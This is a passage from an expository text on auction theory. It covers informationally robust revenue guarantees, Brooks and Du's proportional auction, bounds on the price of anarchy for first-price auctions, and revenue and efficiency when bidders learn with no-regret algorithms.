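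An auction here is any set of rules about what bidders may submit, who gets the item and who pays. The rules must be *participation secure*, meaning each bidder has an option, such as a bid of zero, that never leaves her worse off than staying away. The *guarantee* G(M) of an auction M is its lowest expected revenue over all information structures consistent with the prior and all equilibria. The *potential* P(I) of an information structure I is the highest expected revenue, over all auctions and equilibria, that a seller could earn if she knew the information structure.

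No auction's guarantee can exceed any information structure's potential:

G(M) ≤ P(I).

To see why, suppose that bidders with information I play an equilibrium of auction M. The revenue is at least G(M), the minimum over a set of cases that includes this one, and at most P(I), the maximum over another set that includes it. Brooks and Du allow only finitely many bids and signals in their general theory, so that an equilibrium always exists. Otherwise an auction could have a high guarantee only because it had no equilibrium under the worst information.

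A pair with G(M) = P(I) is a *saddle point*. M then has the highest possible guarantee, since no auction's guarantee exceeds P(I), and I has the lowest possible potential. The first-price auction and the information that minimises its revenue are not a saddle point, because the auction earns 1/6 under that information, while a seller who knew the information could earn 1/3 by posting a price.

The worst case that determines an auction's guarantee may be too unlikely to matter. Brooks and Du imagine one auction that always earns 1 and another that earns 2 in every case except one, where it earns 0. The first has the higher guarantee, but most sellers would prefer the second if the bad case were far-fetched. Brooks and Du therefore use the guarantee to find promising auctions and recommend checking whether the worst case is plausible.

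Participation security can also be too demanding. Suppose two neighbours could share a project that costs 1. The project is almost certainly worth 0.8 to each of them, with a tiny chance that it is worth nothing. If one neighbour chooses the secure option, they can't be made to pay, and the other would have to pay the whole cost, which is more than 0.8. So under any secure rules it is an equilibrium for both to opt out, and the guarantee is zero. Yet for every information structure, there are rules under which the neighbours split the cost whenever their pooled information makes the project worthwhile, for a total gain of nearly 0.6. The highest guarantee is therefore well below the lowest potential. Brooks and Du proved that no such gap exists for a broad class of auctions.

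### Finding the guarantee with a linear program

By the equivalence theorem, an auction's guarantee is its lowest expected revenue in any Bayes correlated equilibrium. We can therefore find it by solving a linear program instead of checking every information structure, which would be infeasible.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program whose solutions limit how low the first can go. *Robust Mechanisms under Common Valuation* (Du, 2016) uses the dual to design auctions. Its simplest example has two bidders and a uniform common value v. Each bidder says yes or no. A bidder who says no pays nothing and gets nothing. A bidder who says yes pays 3/16. If only one bidder says yes, that bidder gets the item, and if both do, a coin toss decides who gets it.

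To find the lowest possible revenue, add up the seller's revenue and what bidders who said no would have gained by saying yes.

| What the bidders say | Revenue | Gain from switching to yes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say no | 0 | v − 3/16 for each | 2v − 3/8 |
| One says yes | 3/16 | v/2 − 3/16 for the other | v/2 |
| Both say yes | 3/8 | None | 3/8 |

In equilibrium, the gains from switching can't be positive on average, or a bidder would switch. Average revenue is therefore at least the average of the last column. Whatever the bidders know, this is at least the average over v of the smallest of the three sums. The smallest sum is 2v − 3/8 for v below 1/4, v/2 for v between 1/4 and 3/4, and 3/8 for v above 3/4. Its average over all v is −1/32 + 4/32 + 3/32 = 3/16.

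This limit is exact. Suppose both bidders get a low signal if v is below 1/4 and a high signal if v is above 3/4, and otherwise a coin toss decides which one gets the high signal while the other gets the low one. A bidder with a low signal expects to gain nothing by saying yes. If bidders say yes only after high signals, the seller earns 3/16. If both bidders know v, they play an equilibrium that earns her about 0.278.

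So even this crude auction guarantees more than the first-price auction's 1/6, and no auction can guarantee much more than it does. *Informationally Robust Optimal Auction Design* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2017) describes an information structure for the same prior with a potential of about 0.285, so no auction's guarantee can exceed that.

### Ranking the familiar formats

The second-price auction does not guarantee the seller any revenue, even when bidders know their own values. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, Ben always bids 1, and Ada always bids 0, so Ben wins and pays nothing. Ada could win only by paying 1, which is at least as much as the item is worth to her. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so this is an equilibrium.

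This equilibrium may be unrealistic, because Ben takes a pointless risk by bidding above his value when bidding his value would be at least as good for him whatever Ada did. But Brooks and Du cite an argument by Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn that bidders in repeated auctions could take turns as the high bidder, which makes second-price auctions vulnerable to collusion. A seller could respond by occasionally applying a secret random reserve price, so that bidders who bid above their values sometimes lose money. This would work only if bidders cared about such small risks.

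These equilibria are harder to rule out when the item has a common value. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a very low bid is then often reasonable, because winning with a higher bid might mean that the item is worth little.

Bergemann and colleagues showed that the first-price auction has the highest guarantee among all formats that earn the same revenue under symmetric independent private values, including second-price auctions, all-pay auctions and mixtures of them. An example with two bidders and a common value uniform between 0 and 1 shows why. In the worst case for the first-price auction, the bidders' signals are independent and the item is worth the higher signal. With these signals, a second-price auction has an equilibrium in which each bidder bids her own signal. She profits if the other signal is lower, and if it is higher, she could win only by paying exactly what the item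 is worth. The price is the lower signal, which averages 1/6. Because the signals are independent and the bidder with the higher signal wins, revenue equivalence gives the same average revenue for every format. Each format therefore has an equilibrium that earns 1/6, so none can guarantee more than the first-price auction, which never earns less than 1/6.

If the seller can assume that signals are affiliated and that bidders use the same increasing bid function, the first-price, second-price and English auctions all guarantee 1/6. Independent signals are a special case of affiliated ones, so the worst case for the first-price auction is still possible and that auction still guarantees 1/6. In Milgrom and Weber's ranking, the second-price and English auctions earn at least as much as the first-price auction for any affiliated signals, so they guarantee at least 1/6 too. They earn exactly 1/6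 with the independent signals just described, so the advantage that Milgrom and Weber found for open auctions disappears in the worst case.

Auctions outside this family can do much better. The next table covers two bidders with a common value of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the item is worth 0.5 on average.

| Auction | Guarantee | Share of the highest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0 | 0% |
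| First-price | 0.086 | 34% |
| Best fixed price | 0.086 | 34% |
| Best random price | 0.187 | 74% |
| A later auction of Du's | 0.240 | 95% |
| Best possible | 0.253 | 100% |

The best fixed price is 0.293. In the worst case, both bidders always refuse it if the item is worthless, and refuse it 41% of the time if the item is worth 1. Bidders who receive the signal to refuse expect the item to be worth exactly 0.293. The seller then makes a sale 29.3% of the time and earns 0.086 on average. Bergemann and colleagues give this revenue as 0.172, apparently because they left out the 1/2 probability that the item is worth anything.

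### The proportional auction

*Optimal Auction Design with Common Values* (Brooks and Du, 2021) finds a saddle point for any number of bidders and any distribution of a common value. With two bidders and a value equally likely to be 0 or 1, it works as follows.

In the worst information structure, Ada and Ben see independent signals, each of which exceeds any number t ≥ 0 with probability e^(−t). If the signals add up to S, the item is worth 1 with probability e^(S − y) when S is below a threshold y, and with probability 1 otherwise. Setting y = 2.674 makes the overall probability that the item is worth 1 equal to 1/2.

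The potential of this structure follows from Myerson's virtual values, in a form that Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer extended to bidders whose values depend on each other's signals. Let w be the item's expected value given both signals. For these signals, a bidder's virtual value is w minus the rate at which w rises with her own signal. Below the threshold, w is an exponential function of S and equals its own rate of increase, so the virtual value is zero. Above it, w is constant at 1, so the virtual value is 1. The seller's revenue is at most the average virtual value of the winner, and therefore at most the probability that S exceeds y:

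(1 + y) e^(−y) = 0.2534.

Many auctions reach this limit under the worst information structure. For example, the seller could post a price of 0.2534, which even a bidder with a signal of 0 would pay. But that price guarantees only 0.084, because bidders with other information would often refuse it. The worst information structure therefore limits what the seller can guarantee but doesn't identify an auction that achieves it.

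In Brooks and Du's *proportional auction*, each bidder submits a number of at least 0. If the bids add up to S, Ada's chance of getting the item is her bid divided by y or S, whichever is larger. The bidders together pay a total T(S), also in proportion to their bids. In the example,

T(S) = 0.1206 (e^S − 1 − S)/S up to the threshold, and T(S) = 0.627 − 0.373/S above it.

| Bids (Ada, Ben) | Chances of getting the item | Seller keeps it | Payments |
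|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 37%, 19% | 44% | 0.106, 0.053 |
| 2, 1 | 67%, 33% | 0% | 0.335, 0.168 |
| 4, 2 | 67%, 33% | 0% | 0.377, 0.188 |

The proof that this auction guarantees 0.2534 resembles the one for the yes-or-no auction. For each value and pair of bids, it adds the seller's revenue to the rate at which the bidders would gain by raising their bids slightly. The payment rule makes this sum 0.627 for every pair of bids if the item is worth 1, and at least −0.121 if it is worth 0. In equilibrium, nobody gains on average by raising their bids slightly. Average revenue is therefore at least (0.627 − 0.121)/2 = 0.253, or 0.2534 with more digits. This equals the potential of the worst information structure, so no auction has a higher guarantee and no information structure has a lower potential.

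The calculation also gives a guarantee when the seller has the wrong prior. Suppose she designed the auction for a probability of 0.5 that the item is worth 1, but the true probability is 0.4. Her guarantee is still at least 0.4 × 0.627 − 0.6 × 0.121, or about 0.179. The best auction for the true prior would guarantee 0.184.

A 2017 design by Bergemann and colleagues has the same guarantee as the proportional auction. Each bidder demands a share of the item, and the seller fills the demands in random order. If Ada demands 0.7 and Ben demands 0.5, Ada gets 0.7 when she goes first and the remaining 0.5 when Ben does, for an average of 0.6. The payment rule is complicated, and Bergemann and colleagues say they find it hard to interpret.

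A larger number of bidders helps the seller much more in a proportional auction than in a first-price auction.

| Number of bidders | First-price guarantee | Proportional guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.378 |
| 100 | 0.152 | 0.460 |

The first-price auction's guarantee never exceeds 0.153, because a single well-informed bidder can still deter the others. The proportional auction's guarantee approaches 0.5, with a shortfall roughly proportional to 1/√N for N bidders. Du (2018) had already constructed auctions whose guarantee approaches the item's full expected value as the number of bidders grows, however the information changes along the way.

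These auctions depend on lotteries, and a bidder may doubt that the seller will honour a 37% chance of winning. The problem is smaller for goods the seller can divide, such as wheat or company shares, because Ada can receive 37% of the total. The seller can't raise her guarantee by choosing at random among several auctions, because one auction with more elaborate bids could reproduce any such choice.

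The worst case in this example is fairly plausible, since independent signals and a value that rises with their average are common assumptions. When the seller must always sell, however, the worst case requires the bidders' combined information to reveal the value exactly. For sellers who consider this unrealistic, Brooks, Du and Alexander Haberman have developed methods for placing an upper limit on what bidders know.

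The seller cannot improve on the proportional auction's guarantee by asking the bidders what their information structure is. With three or more bidders, she could run the best auction for whatever structure a majority reported. Honest reports would be an equilibrium, because no single bidder could change the majority, but so would many coordinated lies, and a guarantee is based on the worst equilibrium. Even if the bidders always reported honestly, this auction could guarantee no more than the proportional one, because the potential of the worst structure already allows for the seller's favourite equilibrium.

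### Known values and unknown beliefs

The proportional auction is for bidders who may know very little about the item. In Chung and Ely's 2007 result, bidders know their own values, but the seller doesn't know what they believe about each other. For regular distributions, under the worst such beliefs, she can do no better than a *dominant-strategy auction*, in which reporting your true value is best whatever the others do.

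Myerson's example with correlated values shows how beliefs can have this effect. Each of two bidders has a value of 10 or 100, and their values are equal with probability 2/3. Side bets earn the seller 70 if the bidders' beliefs are correct, while the best dominant-strategy auction earns 66⅔.

Now suppose that bidders with a value of 100 correctly believe that the other bidder's value is 100 with probability 2/3. Bidders with a value of 10 believe that this probability is 1/2, although it is really 1/3. Consider a bet that pays a bidder c if the other's value is low and costs her c if it is high. A low bidder thinks the bet is fair, while a high bidder would expect to lose c/3. If the seller attaches the bet to a claim of 10, lying becomes less attractive to high bidders, and the seller can charge them c/3 more. But low bidders win the bet two times in three, so the seller loses c/3 on each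 of them. The two types are equally common, so the seller's gains and losses cancel. The same is true of every other payment that depends on the other bidder's value, so under these beliefs no auction earns more than 66⅔.

The low bidders in this example are mistaken about each other, which a common prior wouldn't allow. Brooks and Du think how much this matters depends on how strongly one expects experience to align people's beliefs, and on whether these particular mistakes are plausible. Later papers by Yi-Chun Chen and Jiangtao Li, and by Takuro Yamashita and Shuguang Zhu, extended the result to other problems, but they also give examples where regularity fails and another mechanism is strictly better.

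Tilman Börgers objected in 2017 that the seller could instead use the auction to learn the bidders' beliefs. Brooks and Du reject this approach as too complicated for bidders.

### When the seller knows only an average

Chung and Ely assume the seller knows the distribution of values exactly. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume she knows only that values lie between 0 and 1 and the average of either the highest or the second-highest value. In both cases, they find that a *Bayesian* auction, in which honesty need only be best on average given a bidder's beliefs, cannot guarantee her more than a dominant-strategy auction, even if the values may be correlated in any way.

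Suppose there are two bidders and the second-highest value averages 1/3, as it does for independent uniform values. A second-price auction without a reserve then earns exactly 1/3 on average if bidders bid their values, however those values are correlated. No auction can guarantee more if there is one such distribution under which no auction earns more. Let the values be independent, with each at least x with probability 0.184/x for x between 0.184 and 1. Any fixed price in this range would earn 0.184 on average from a single bidder, so the virtual value is zero except at a value of exactly 1, which each bidder has with probability 0.184. The most the seller can earn on average is the probability that at least one bidder has that value, 1 − 0.816², which is 1/3.

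A reserve price would lower this guarantee. A reserve of 1/2 is optimal when values are independent and uniform. But if both bidders always valued the item at 1/3, it would not sell at that reserve, even though the average second-highest value is 1/3 in both cases. Bachrach and colleagues prove that any positive reserve, fixed or random, reduces the guarantee in this setting.

If the seller knows only that the *highest* value averages 2/3, the worst case is one with no competition. Suppose Ben's value is always 0 and Ada's is at least x with probability 0.305/x, for x between 0.305 and 1. Her value then averages 2/3, and the seller can earn at most 0.305 from her.

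A second-price auction with a random reserve guarantees this amount. The seller draws the reserve r between a = 0.305 and 1, with a density proportional to 1/r. If the highest value is v, she receives at least r whenever r is below v, so her average revenue over reserves is at least (v − a)/ln(1/a). The average of v is 2/3, so she earns on average at least (0.667 − 0.305)/1.189, or about 0.305. A fixed reserve would be riskier, because the highest value might often fall just below it.

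| What the seller knows about the two values | Best auction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent and uniform | Second-price, reserve of 1/2 | 0.417 |
| They are independent with the same distribution, and the higher averages 2/3 | Second-price, random reserve | 0.343 |
| The lower averages 1/3 | Second-price, no reserve | 0.333 |
| The higher averages 2/3 | Second-price, random reserve | 0.305 |

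Earlier papers had recommended random reserve prices for sellers who know the distribution of each bidder's value, or its average, but not how the values are correlated. Those papers mostly compared auctions within restricted classes, whereas Bachrach and colleagues allow any participation-secure auction.

Their result is consistent with Cremer and McLean's. A seller who knows the correlation can often use side bets to collect the bidders' entire surplus, but one who doesn't must plan for the distributions in these examples, where the values are independent and side bets are useless. Bachrach and colleagues use a seller who knows only the two averages as a benchmark, and don't suggest that real sellers know nothing else.

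All these guarantees assume that bidders bid their true values because doing so is a dominant strategy. If a guarantee must hold in every equilibrium, the second-price auction without a reserve again guarantees nothing, since Ben can bid 1 and Ada can bid 0. The random reserve does better because it gives Ben a reason to lower his bid. If his value is 0.5 and he always bids 1, he sometimes wins and pays a reserve of 0.9.

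## Where do results on efficiency and learning bidders depend on independence?

If the seller has no use for the item, the total gain from a sale, or *welfare*, is the winner's value, because the price only moves money from the winner to the seller. A first-price auction maximises welfare when bidders have independent private values from the same distribution, but it may not if the distributions differ. Vickrey solved a case in which Ada's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Ben's is uniform between 0 and 2. Ada bids 0.465 when her value is 0.8, but Ben bids only 0.431 when his value is 1, because he expects weaker competition. Ada then wins although she values the item less. On average, such outcomes reduce welfare by about 2% of the maximum.

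The *price of anarchy* of an auction format is the smallest ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best possible welfare, over all numbers of bidders, value distributions and equilibria. Solving for the equilibrium is rarely possible when bidders differ, but *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) explains how to find a lower bound on this ratio without doing so.

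### A deviation that uses only the bidder's own value

Syrgkanis and Tardos derive their limit of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, from one change of bid that every bidder could make. A bidder with value v could abandon her equilibrium bid and draw a random bid b between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with density 1/(v − b). The density integrates to ln(v) − ln(v/e) = 1.

If the highest rival bid is p, she wins whenever b is above p, and then gains v − b. Her average gain is

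∫ (v − b) × 1/(v − b) db = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

where the integral runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. If p is above that range she never wins and gains 0, which is more than the formula gives. With a value of 1, for example, she gains 0.332 on average against a rival bid of 0.3, and nothing against a rival bid of 0.7. In every case she gains at least (1 − 1/e)v − p, and never less than 0.

Now apply this to all the bidders. In equilibrium, each earns at least what the random bid would earn on average. For the bidder with the highest value we use the limit (1 − 1/e)v − p, and p is at most the price the seller actually receives. For everyone else we use 0. The bidders' total gain is therefore at least

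(1 − 1/e) × (highest value) − price,

averaged over all cases. Adding the seller's revenue to both sides cancels the price, and welfare is at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible. A simpler proof has each bidder consider bidding v/2, which earns at least v/2 − p and gives a limit of 1/2.

Ada only has to know v to make the random bid, not whether her value is the highest. The inequality also holds for every combination of values and bids, so it holds on average however the values are correlated, as Roughgarden and colleagues point out. If Ada has learned something about Ben, she can ignore it and make the random bid anyway, so her equilibrium bid must do at least as well. The 63% limit thus applies to every Bayes correlated equilibrium in the known-values case.

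### The worst cases with correlated and independent values

The 1 − 1/e efficiency guarantee can't be improved when bidders' values are correlated. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (Jin and Lu, 2022) builds on an example that Syrgkanis published in 2014. Ada's value is always 1. Ben and Carol always have the same value as each other, which is at most x with probability (1/e)/(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e. Ben and Carol both bid their full value because each knows that the other would outbid any lower offer.

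If Ada bids b, she wins with probability 0.368/(1 − b) and gains 1 − b if she wins, so every bid up to 0.632 earns her 0.368 on average. If she bids 0 and wins ties at that price, she gets the item only when Ben and Carol value it at 0, which happens 36.8% of the time. Their value averages 0.264 overall, so welfare is 0.368 + 0.264 = 0.632, compared with 1 if Ada always won.

Ada would be equally happy to bid 0.632 and always win, which would be a fully efficient equilibrium. Jin and Lu rule it out by giving Ada a tiny chance of valuing the item at 0 and adjusting the other distribution slightly. Low bids then become strictly better for her, the inefficient equilibrium is the only one, and its welfare is nearly the same as before.

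Ben and Carol bid so aggressively because their values are identical. Bidders with independent values bid below their values, which lets Ada win at a lower price. In an earlier paper, Jin and Lu proved that with independent values the price of anarchy is exactly 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%. In their worst case, Ada almost always has a value of 1 and faces many bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. The table compares the two worst cases.

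| | Ben and Carol share one value | Many rivals with independent values |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value any rival can have | 0.632 | 0.729 |
| Highest bid any rival makes | 0.632 | 0.459 |
| Ada's average gain | 0.368 | 0.541 |
| Ada's chance of winning | 37% | 67% |
| Welfare, when the best possible is 1 | 0.632 | 0.865 |

The 86.5% figure applies when bidders know only their own values and the prior. If they may also have information about each other, the lowest possible efficiency for independent values is between 63.2% and 86.5%, and Jin and Lu listed its exact value as an open problem in 2022. In the best case, some Bayes correlated equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to full efficiency however the values are correlated, because the bidder with the highest value can bid the second-highest value while the others bid slightly less than their own values.

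### Bidders who don't know their own values

The random bid doesn't help a bidder who doesn't know v. In an earlier example with independent uniform values, each bidder saw only the other's value and bid half of it, and welfare was half of the best possible. Ada expects the item to be worth 1/2, so suppose she makes the random bid for that value, somewhere between 0 and 0.316. The proof's formula keeps her value at 1/2 whatever Ben bids, so a lower bid from him means a larger gain for her. If he bids 0.1, the formula gives her an average gain of 0.216. But Ben bids half of her value, so a bid of 0.1 means that the item is worth only 0.2 to her, and she loses 0.017 on average.

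As the number of bidders grows, the share of the possible value that is lost can approach 100%. Suppose exactly one of ten bidders values the item at 1 and the others value it at 0. Each bidder privately sees a number from 1 to 10. The last digit of the sum identifies the bidder who values the item, but no single number gives any information about who that is. Each bidder therefore expects the item to be worth 0.1 to them, and all bidding 0.1 is an equilibrium. A lottery among the tied bidders picks the right one 10% of the time, although the ten could identify that person by pooling their numbers. With N bidders the same construction gives 1/N, so no fixed percentage of the possible value can be guaranteed for all auctions in which values depend on other people's signals.

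### Proofs that rely on imagined rivals

Roughgarden and colleagues describe a general method for such proofs. Let d_i be a deviation for bidder i, and suppose that for every combination of values and bids

(total gain if each bidder i alone switched to d_i) ≥ λ × (best possible welfare) − μ × (revenue),

with μ at least 1. An auction with this property is *smooth*. The first-price auction has λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1. If each d_i depends only on bidder i's own value, the auction is *smooth with private deviations*, and welfare in equilibrium is at least λ/μ of the best possible under any correlation of values.

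Many auctions are smooth only with deviations that depend on other bidders' values. In an all-pay auction, for example, the bidder with the highest value v can draw a bid uniformly between 0 and v. Against a highest rival bid of p, she wins with probability at least 1 − p/v and pays v/2 on average, so her expected payoff is at least v/2 − p. This gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, provided that everyone else's deviation is to bid 0. In a first-price auction, bidders with lower values could also try the random bid at no risk, because losers pay nothing. In an all-pay auction they would pay even when they lose, so each bidder has to know whether her value is the highest.

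With independent values, Ada can get around this by drawing an imaginary value for Ben from the prior. If her own value is higher, she makes the random bid, and otherwise she bids 0. Ben's actual bid depends on his real value, which is independent of both Ada's value and the imaginary one. So on average she gains as much as if the imaginary value were real and Ben's bid came from an unrelated auction. The proof still works because the smoothness inequality holds for every combination of values and bids, including those that would never occur together. The all-pay auction therefore achieves at least half of the best possible welfare in every Bayesian Nash equilibrium with independent private values.

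Under correlation, Ben's bid tends to be high when Ada's value is high, so she can't treat it as unrelated to her value. The effect can be large in an auction of many items. Suppose that 100 bidders each want one item, and that each sees ten items she values equally. Nine of these form a common pool that everybody wants, and one appeals to her alone, but she can't tell which is which. The best allocation gives each bidder the item that only she wants. In the usual proof, a bidder deviates by bidding half her value on the item she would receive in the best allocation. If she has to guess which item that is, nine times in ten she picks a pool item. About 90 bidders then bid on nine items, so the sum of their gains subtracts the price of each pool item about ten times instead of once. That makes μ about 10, and the limit falls from 50% to 5%.

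Correlation between bidders' values can lower equilibrium welfare itself, as well as weaken the guarantee that can be proved. In an example in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012), a random set of √n items is the common pool for 3n bidders, who each want one item and bid in separate first-price auctions. The best possible welfare exceeds equilibrium welfare by a factor that grows at least as fast as n^(1/6). With independent values, equilibrium welfare in these auctions is at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible.

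That figure is also exact for separate auctions, even when everyone's values are public. Suppose two bidders value each of two items at 1, and each can bid on only one. In one equilibrium, each tosses a coin to pick an item and bids at most x with probability x/(1 − x), for x up to 1/2. Half the time they pick the same item and the other goes unsold, so average welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With n bidders and n items, this ratio falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

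As a rule of thumb, Roughgarden and colleagues expect private deviations to be available when bidders can fully express their preferences in their bids. When bidders can express them only partly, as in separate auctions for related items, the proofs usually require independence.

### Bidders that learn

All of this assumes that bidders have found an equilibrium. Many bidders in online advertising are programs that adjust their bids from experience. Such programs are commonly judged by their *regret*, which is how much more the best fixed bid would have earned against the same rival bids. For example, suppose Ada values the item at 1 in four successive auctions.

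| Auction | Highest rival bid | Ada's bid | Her gain | Gain from always bidding just above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

She earned 0.25 per auction and could have earned 0.45, so her average regret is 0.2. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret falls to zero or below as the number of auctions grows, whatever the rivals do. Several simple algorithms achieve this. One keeps a weight for each possible bid and raises the weights of bids that would have done well.

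The welfare limits extend to such bidders almost without change. The earlier proof assumed only that no bidder would do better by switching to the random bid. If Ada has no regret about any fixed bid, she has none about a random mixture of fixed bids either. We can therefore average the same inequality over many auctions instead of over the probabilities of an equilibrium. In the long run, welfare is still at least 63% of the best possible.

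Learning takes bidders to a *Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium* (BCCE), which is not in general a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A BCCE is a decision rule under which no player gains by ignoring the recommendations and taking the same action every time. A BCE also requires that no player gains by responding differently to each recommendation. Because the alternative in a BCCE is chosen beforehand, we compare only two averages for each bidder, the payoff from following the recommendations and the payoff from the fixed action, both taken over all values, signals and recommendations.

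The difference is large even when both bidders know that an item is worth exactly 1 to each of them. In every BCE the price is then 1. Now suppose the mediator draws a single bid for both of them, which is at most b with probability 0.368/(1 − b), for b between 0 and 0.632. The price averages 0.264, and each bidder gains half of the remaining 0.736, or 0.368. A bidder who always bid b instead would win with probability 0.368/(1 − b) and gain 1 − b when winning, which also averages 0.368. Neither bidder has any regret, but the outcome is not a BCE because either would want to bid slightly more after hearing a recommendation.

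Learning can also result in the item going to a bidder who doesn't value it most. When values differ and are public, every BCE is efficient, but a BCCE may achieve only 63% of the best possible welfare, or 81% if nobody bids above their value.

### Learning when values change from one auction to the next

A bidder may have a new value in each auction. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, extend the analysis to this case, assuming independent private values and measuring regret separately for each value. For example, Ada's results in the auctions where her value was 0.8 are compared with those of the best single bid for that value. Hartline and colleagues treat the game as one with complete information in which chance determines who takes part. They prove that play approaches a BCCE in which each bidder may choose a different fixed alternative for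 each value, and that the welfare limits for smooth games with public values still apply.

The welfare result relies on independence in two ways. Its argument has each bidder imagine her rivals, which works only if their values are independent of hers. The rivals' bids must also be independent of her value. Learning algorithms meet this condition automatically because each one settles how it would bid for every possible value before it sees the actual values. But a mediator who knows everyone's values could make Ben's bid depend on Ada's value even when the values are independent, and the argument would then fail. Fujii therefore requires more than independent private values. His limits cover outcomes that a mediator could produce by drawing a complete bidding plan for each player without seeing the values, a property he calls *strategy representability*.

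Fujii also considers coarse equilibria unnatural because players must follow a recommendation even after learning that they would gain by disobeying it. He asks what outcomes bidders would reach if they compared their past results with more flexible alternatives.

| What the bidder compares her record with | What play approaches |
|---|---|
| One fixed bid for each value | The coarse equilibrium of Hartline and colleagues |
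| Replacing each bid by another, with a separate rule for each value | Agent normal form correlated equilibrium |
| Replacing each complete bidding plan by another | Strategic form correlated equilibrium |
| Using the bids she made for some other value, then changing those | Communication equilibrium with strategy representability |

He calls the last comparison *untruthful swap regret*, because it includes the payoff from pretending to have a different value. Ada might find, for instance, that whenever her value was 0.8 she should have used the bids she had been making for 0.6, and should have raised the ones at 0.3 to 0.35. Fujii gives an efficient algorithm for which this regret, added up over T auctions, grows no faster than

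√(T × max(log K, M log M)),

for K possible values and M possible bids, apart from constant factors and a small extra term. The average per auction therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and he proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The number of values matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. Comparing complete plans is much harder, since a bidder with 20 possible values and 10 possible bids has 10²⁰ plans. *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* reports learning methods that need even fewer rounds to come close to a correlated equilibrium of a Bayesian game, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of types at all.

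Under independent private values, there is some reason to expect even the weaker kind of learning to lead to the familiar equilibrium. Take two bidders with independent uniform values, and suppose that in each auction both bid the same fraction r of their values, where r may vary from one auction to the next. With value v, Ada wins with probability v and gains v²(1 − r). If she had bid v/2 instead, she would have won whenever Ben's value was below v/(2r), and for small v she would have gained v²/(4r) on average. She has no regret only if

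average of [r + 1/(4r)] ≤ 1.

But r + 1/(4r) is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when r = 1/2. So the bidders must almost always bid half their values, as in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In 2024, Mete Şeref Ahunbay and Martin Bichler proved more generally that with symmetric independent private values, whatever their distribution, the Bayesian Nash equilibrium is the only BCCE in which all bidders use the same smooth, increasing bid function.

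### What learning can do to revenue without independence

With a common value, learning bidders can end up far from any equilibrium of the usual kind. Linchen Zhang gives a simple case in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*. An item is worth 0 or 1 to both bidders with equal probability. Both see the value v and bid v/3, so each gains (1/2) × (1/2) × (2/3) = 1/6 on average. A fixed bid does worse:

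- A bid between 0 and 1/3 wins only when the item is worthless.
- A bid of exactly 1/3 loses 1/3 on worthless items and ties for valuable ones, and averages 0.
- A higher bid δ always wins and earns 1/2 − δ, which is less than 1/6.

The rule is therefore a BCCE. It isn't a BCE, because a bidder who hears "1/3" knows that the item is worth 1, and could double her chance of winning by bidding a little more. She can't exploit this with a single fixed bid, which would also win all the worthless items.

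The same effect lowers the revenue a seller can count on. Zhang defines the *coarse revenue guarantee* as the lowest expected revenue over all information structures and all BCCE. The 2017 revenue guarantee of Bergemann, Brooks and Morris uses BCE instead. For the first-price auction, Zhang shows that it is enough to consider rules under which everyone submits the same bid. Any BCCE can be turned into such a rule by having all bidders submit the highest rival bid that a randomly chosen bidder faced. A fixed alternative bid earns the same as before on average, because whether it wins depends only on the highest rival bid. The price never rises, so obeying is at least as attractive as before and the new rule is also a BCCE.

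If two bidders have a common value that is uniform between 0 and 1, the worst case is as follows. Both bid 0 when v is below 0.673, and otherwise both bid

(v² − 0.453)/(2v),

which rises to 0.274 at v = 1. Each bidder gains 0.226 on average. Someone who always made the bid that this formula gives for a value w would win whenever v was below w, and would gain w²/2 − (w² − 0.453)/2 = 0.226, whatever w was. The seller collects only 0.047 on average, and two-thirds of the time she gives the item away.

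More bidders help, because each bidder's share of the gains gets smaller while the temptation to outbid the others doesn't.

| Number of bidders | Lowest revenue in any BCE | Lowest revenue in any BCCE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.242 |

Both columns approach 1/4 as the number of bidders N grows. The BCE figure's shortfall from that limit is proportional to 1/N, while the gap between the two columns shrinks more slowly, in proportion to (log N)/N. Sellers who face only a few learning bidders can therefore lose the most. A reserve price of 0.148 would raise the two-bidder guarantee from 0.047 to 0.106. A second-price or English auction would lower both that guarantee and the BCE guarantee to 0.

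The value distribution also matters. If the item is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the coarse guarantee with two bidders is 0.040, and the lowest revenue in any BCE is 0.086. Zhang proves that this is the worst distribution with an average of 1/2 and a maximum of 1, so a seller who knows only the average and maximum is guaranteed at least 0.040.

When values differ across bidders, the worst case need not involve identical bids, because a mediator can raise the bidders' total gain by steering the item to the bidder who values it most. Zhang gives only a lower bound on revenue for this case. For two independent uniform values that the bidders may not know, the bound is about 0.018, and it isn't known whether revenue can fall that low. The lowest revenue in any BCE is 0.096.

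These figures don't change if bidders track regret separately for each signal, as long as the analyst allows any information structure, because the signals may reveal nothing on their own. The figures can rise if an algorithm's inputs are informative about the item. In the example with a value of 0 or 1, if a program kept separate records for valuable and worthless items, those records would soon show that bidding more than 1/3 for the valuable ones would have earned more.

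## What can bids reveal when the bidders' information is unknown?

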